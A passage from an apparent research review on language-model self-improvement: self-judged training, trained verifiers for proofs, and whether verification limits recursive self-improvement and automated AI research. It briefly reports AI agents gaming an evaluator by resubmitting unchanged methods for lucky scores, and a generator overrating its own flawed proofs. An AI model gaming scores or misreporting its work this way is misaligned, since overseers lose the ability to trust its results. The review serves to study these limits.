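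The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. Training then made answers with mostly favourable verdicts more likely relative to those with mostly unfavourable ones. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. The best self-judged result, 44.8%, came from following the first round with a second on puzzles with four or five people.

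Qi and colleagues compare all these results with an oracle figure of 53.3% and report a shortfall of roughly 8 to 13 points. Because that figure also comes from a two-stage run, with true labels on the four- and five-person puzzles, the fair comparison is with 44.8%. A single oracle round on the smaller puzzles reached 46.6%, 5.9 points better than a single self-judged round. The two-stage run reached 53.3% whether its first stage used true labels or the model's own verdicts. The model's judgement was therefore good enough for a first stage on easy puzzles, but true labels made a large difference on the harder ones.

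The gains from repeated self-judged rounds are also somewhat overstated, because each round's result comes from the best of four voting thresholds, and finding the best one requires true answers. In the third round, the other three thresholds left the model less accurate than the best model from the second. Replacing the third round with an oracle round raised accuracy to 52.6%, so the model could still learn from these puzzles when it had reliable labels.

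Qi and colleagues see their results as support for sharpening, because accuracy rose while pass@32 barely moved, going from 78.0% to 78.8% over three rounds. But pass@32 means little on these puzzles, because a puzzle with five people has only 32 possible answers, and random guessing would achieve about 60% across the test set. MATH500, a set of maths problems on which guessing rarely works, gives better evidence. Three rounds there raised accuracy from 75.8% to 78.3%, while pass@32 went from 93.8% to 94.0%. Diversity didn't fall as it had for Song and colleagues, perhaps because repeated votes kept more wrong answers out of the training data.

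The maths gains were small even though the model trained on 20,000 examples from a broad set of reasoning problems. Doubling the number of examples brought little further improvement and lowered accuracy on two of the tests.

### Does scale help?

The strongest self-judged result came from a larger model and a different procedure. The model criticised and revised an answer for up to four rounds, rather than only choosing among its answers. If it rejected one version and accepted the next, the two became a training pair. The table compares this with one round of ordinary self-judged training and one oracle round.

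| Model | Before training | Self-judged | Self-judged with revision | Oracle | Share of oracle gain achieved with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

These results support the view that scale helps. With revision, the 12-billion-parameter model came within a point of the oracle result. Without revision, it achieved 59% of the oracle gain, about the same as the 4-billion model's 62%, so its advantage seems to come from using criticism to write better answers. Revision can also make right answers wrong. In a sample of 100 puzzles, one round of revision by the 4-billion model corrected 27 answers and spoiled 12. The 1-billion model spoiled nearly as many as it corrected.

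But the 12-billion-parameter model nearly matched only one oracle round. A second oracle stage on harder puzzles added 6.7 points for the 4-billion model, and Qi and colleagues report no second stage for the larger one. Model family matters as well as size. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4% with revision and to 30.6% with true labels. Revision therefore achieved only 16% of the oracle gain, a far lower share than the smaller Gemma model reached.

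Qi and colleagues report repeated rounds only for the 4-billion-parameter model, so their results don't show whether a larger model could keep improving for longer. Song and colleagues' experiments suggest that it couldn't, at least by filtering alone, since the generation–verification gap disappeared about as quickly in their 72-billion-parameter model as in their 7-billion-parameter one.

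## Whether better verifiers can keep improvement going, and what follows for recursive self-improvement

A self-improvement loop stalls when the verifier can no longer distinguish the generator's remaining mistakes from its right answers. Some researchers think developers can avoid this by training the verifier too, so that it improves along with the generator.

### A trained verifier for written proofs

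In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek tried this on written proofs, a task where they initially saw no useful gap between generation and verification. Reinforcement learning on maths usually rewards a correct final answer, which a program can check. But a proof needs every step to hold, and models trained on final answers often approved proofs with obvious flaws.

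Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof, had a model write the proofs, and had mathematicians score a random sample of them. The mathematicians gave 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and predict the mathematicians' score, with a reward that was lower the further its prediction was from theirs.

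This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while citing errors that weren't there. The experts therefore scored the verifier's criticisms as well, and the researchers used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether each alleged error is real. Including its verdict in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96. But the meta-verifier also graded that quality, so part of the rise may come from training the verifier to suit that particular grader.

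Next came the generator, which earned the verifier's score as its reward. When it had to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore set aside part of the reward for honest self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depends on how closely the generator predicts the verifier's score and on whether its criticisms are valid. A generator that writes a worthless proof can still receive a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof accurately, but it receives nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. For a proof that scores 0.5, the reward is at most 0.62 if the generator rates it accurately and at most 0.50 if it overrates it.

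As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to label them. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated automatic checks. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether to uphold each analysis that reported a problem. If it upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it upheld no criticism, the proof counted as correct. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two iterations they used no human labels at all, and in their quality checks the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

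Repeated checking uses more computing power to produce better labels. If one pass has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent passes will catch it at least once 99.9% of the time, and training can then teach the verifier to catch it in fewer passes. But if the verifier can't detect a flaw at all, more passes won't help, and the flawed proof enters the training data labeled as correct. The repeated verdicts in *Mind the Gap* also showed that passes by the same model aren't fully independent.

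The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The model used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem, checking each one 64 times and revising the best for up to 16 rounds.

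These scores show that a trained verifier can guide a generator towards correct proofs of hard problems. They don't show how the gap changed from one iteration to the next, or how many more iterations would have helped. A test on shortlisted Olympiad problems comes closer to measuring the gap. Out of 32 attempts, the proofs that the generator rated highest scored well above its average proof, though the system's own verifier assigned those scores.

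### Learning to find errors without the answer

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a way to train a verifier without expensive expert scores. A model that can't find the flaw in its own solution can often find it when it also sees a correct one, because it only has to compare the two. Wu and Raghunathan used these comparisons to train the same model as a verifier.

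The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student receives a problem and an attempted solution, and writes a verdict with feedback. The teacher also receives the reference solution. Training moves the student's probabilities for each piece of its feedback towards the teacher's. It seems to matter that the student learns from text it wrote itself, because training it to copy the teacher's feedback brought no gain. A further reward encourages correct verdicts.

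Once trained, the verifier works without reference solutions. It criticises the generator's answer and the generator revises it, repeating until the verifier accepts the answer or they reach 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan tested this with Qwen3-8B on the hardest science questions, which were those the model had failed to solve in earlier attempts.

| Verifier for Qwen3-8B | Hardest science questions | Hard science questions |
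|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Untrained | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Self-trained | 21.0% | 42.4% |

The untrained verifier is the fairer baseline because it also lets the generator revise. Even so, training the verifier raised accuracy tenfold on the hardest questions. Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times as large, reached only 8.0% on them.

Training mattered more than size for the verifier as well. On hard maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter generator reached 26.4% with a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier, almost the 27.4% it reached with one of its own size. The scaling result for base models therefore doesn't determine how well a model of a given size can check answers.

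Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator inside this loop, rewarding it when its final revised answer was right. They started from a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its first-attempt accuracy without a verifier rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard maths and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems. Ordinary training for the same number of extra steps brought no gain. They ran only one round, so the result shows that better feedback can restart improvement but not that the process can be repeated.

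### What enters from outside

Both systems depend on information that the model didn't produce. In DeepSeekMath-V2, experts provided it by scoring proofs and criticisms. The last two iterations added no human labels, but they used a verifier and meta-verifier that had learned from the earlier labels. Wu and Raghunathan supplied reference solutions to train the verifier, and true answers to reward both its verdicts and the generator's final answers.

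In one of their variants, the generator criticised its own attempts, with no specially trained verifier and no reference solutions, but training still relied on oracle supervision. The reward came from comparing the final answer with the true one, so a wrong answer earned nothing even if the model found it convincing. Averaged over the hard and hardest maths problems, the generator's first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% when the trained verifier gave the feedback. Self-criticism therefore achieved about four-fifths of the gain made with the trained verifier.

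An outside verifier also has to be good enough to help. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that GPT-5.4-mini produced a correct answer in at least one of several attempts on 54.7% of problems, but selected a correct answer on only 41.9%. A stronger verifier from another model family improved selection by 3.5 points, while a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse. The paper calls the shortfall between producing and selecting correct answers a ceiling on same-model self-improvement. But it also reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the possible gain from sampling, which implies that its accuracy on a single attempt was about 35%. Choosing among its own answers therefore raised its accuracy by about 7 points, a sizeable generation–verification gap in Song and colleagues' sense.

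Whether any of this counts as self-improvement depends partly on the definition. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, allow outside verifiers and even teacher models, provided that the loop runs without continuous human supervision. The last two iterations of DeepSeekMath-V2 meet that definition, but they are not evidence that a model could have reached the same point using only its own judgement.

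### A model retraining itself and AI doing AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve other AI systems, which then continue the process. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design better successors. Song and colleagues don't claim that their loop leads to recursive self-improvement, and they consider indefinite improvement unrealistic without new information.

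AI systems that do AI research can obtain new information by running experiments. Nobody knows for certain which of two training methods will produce the better model until someone tries them, and the result doesn't depend on what the system believed beforehand. Benchmarks with answer keys and proof checkers also provide feedback that doesn't depend on the system's judgement. The information-theoretic limit on self-training therefore doesn't apply to such systems. The gap's collapse within a few rounds on school maths is weak evidence that automated research would stall, and a large gap there would also be weak evidence that it would lead to rapid improvement.

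Improvement can be recursive without an AI rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process spread across AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, which is recursive if the gains from one cycle increase the capacity to make further gains. By this definition, AI could do most of the work in a laboratory without the process being recursive, if its contributions didn't make later research more productive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs. This would measure AI's share of the work, but not whether that work makes later research more productive.

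*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts a stricter test from Duan and colleagues. Recursion is "structural" if a system's change to itself controls a later round of improvement. It is "effective" only if the change also leads to better successors on a comparable budget, as judged by independent assessment.

### Does verification limit recursive self-improvement?

Optimists and sceptics about recursive self-improvement often agree that verification is the bottleneck, but disagree about how far developers can ease it. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) argues that self-improvement can enter any field where results can be checked, and that capability determines only whether doing so is worthwhile. It recommends building more verifiers while keeping the standard used to judge success outside the system's control.

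In *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, Catalini treats the effort of checking results as dependent on the field. Results in mathematics and software can be checked quickly and with little effort, so the self-improvement loop can run at machine speed. In business strategy and frontier science, feedback is slow and the loop "grinds to a halt".

DeepSeekMath-V2 is evidence against a fixed boundary around what can be checked automatically, since written proofs were difficult to check this way until someone trained a verifier for them. But Shao and colleagues had reliable labels to start from because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof correct. Fields where experts disagree, or learn who was right only years later, lack such labels.

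*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that more computing power speeds up the search for improvements but doesn't make the search recursive. The paper says a recursive search requires the system to test changes against a measure of genuine capability, and the successful changes to make it better at finding and testing more. It would count as strong evidence against this view if a system kept making externally verified discoveries across changing fields without independent evaluation or an equivalent mechanism inside its loop, according to the paper. Neither DeepSeekMath-V2 nor self-trained verification is such a system.

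*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a more general limit on any gate that must accept or reject each change a program proposes to itself. If the changes can be arbitrary programs that refer to the gate, no gate that always reaches a decision can guarantee that it will accept every real improvement and reject every false one. This still leaves plenty of room for progress in practice, because a cautious gate can reject some good changes and developers can restrict which changes a system may propose. The paper also warns, more practically, that accepted changes can raise a measured score in every round while true performance falls.

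### Research with a measurable target

AI agents already do well at research when a score shows whether they have succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and received scores from a separate evaluator. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw.

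The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is better evidence that agents can search through many methods with little effort than that they have better ideas than researchers.

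When agents optimised one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, which exploits a verifier's errors. People had also chosen the problems and validated the benchmarks. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that automating such "number-go-up" tasks still leaves people to decide which numbers are worth raising.

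Agents can also choose good experiments if they see the results. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks and had a separate, fixed coding agent carry out the experiments the models designed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is evidence of skill within a given problem, but the tasks didn't test whether the model could pick a problem worth solving.

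### Judging research without a score

Models do much worse when they have to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Human researchers scored an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

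The benchmark is small, with a margin of error of about 10 points for each model, so it is weak evidence of which model is best. Its labels are opinions about proposals, not results from carrying them out. Human agreement was only 53% before researchers discussed their disagreements, and Baig and colleagues then kept pairs with confident judgements and clear differences in score. A model that disagrees with the labels could occasionally be right. Still, most models were close to chance on cases that experts found relatively clear, which is a poor sign for a loop in which AI must choose its own research directions.

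*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched human communities in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. This test may penalise good ideas that nobody pursued, but it doesn't depend on a panel's opinion of the proposals.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks whose success is easy to check. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also concludes, from early evidence, that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

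These results describe current systems, and a model doesn't need perfect judgement to make progress. If experiments take few resources, it can try many poor ideas and keep the few that work, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. Judgement matters most when each experiment takes many resources, or when no experiment can show whether the result is what people wanted.

### Forecasts from compute

Song and colleagues' conjecture suggests that researchers could forecast a model's relative gap from its pretraining compute. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. This is a reason not to extend such a forecast to AI progress as a whole, since a curve fitted to older models could badly misjudge a new one trained with the same compute.

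Kaplan notes that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. It therefore misses improvements made at that stage, which is where Shao and colleagues built their verifier. Automated researchers could also discover better algorithms without waiting for more chips, though they would still need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.
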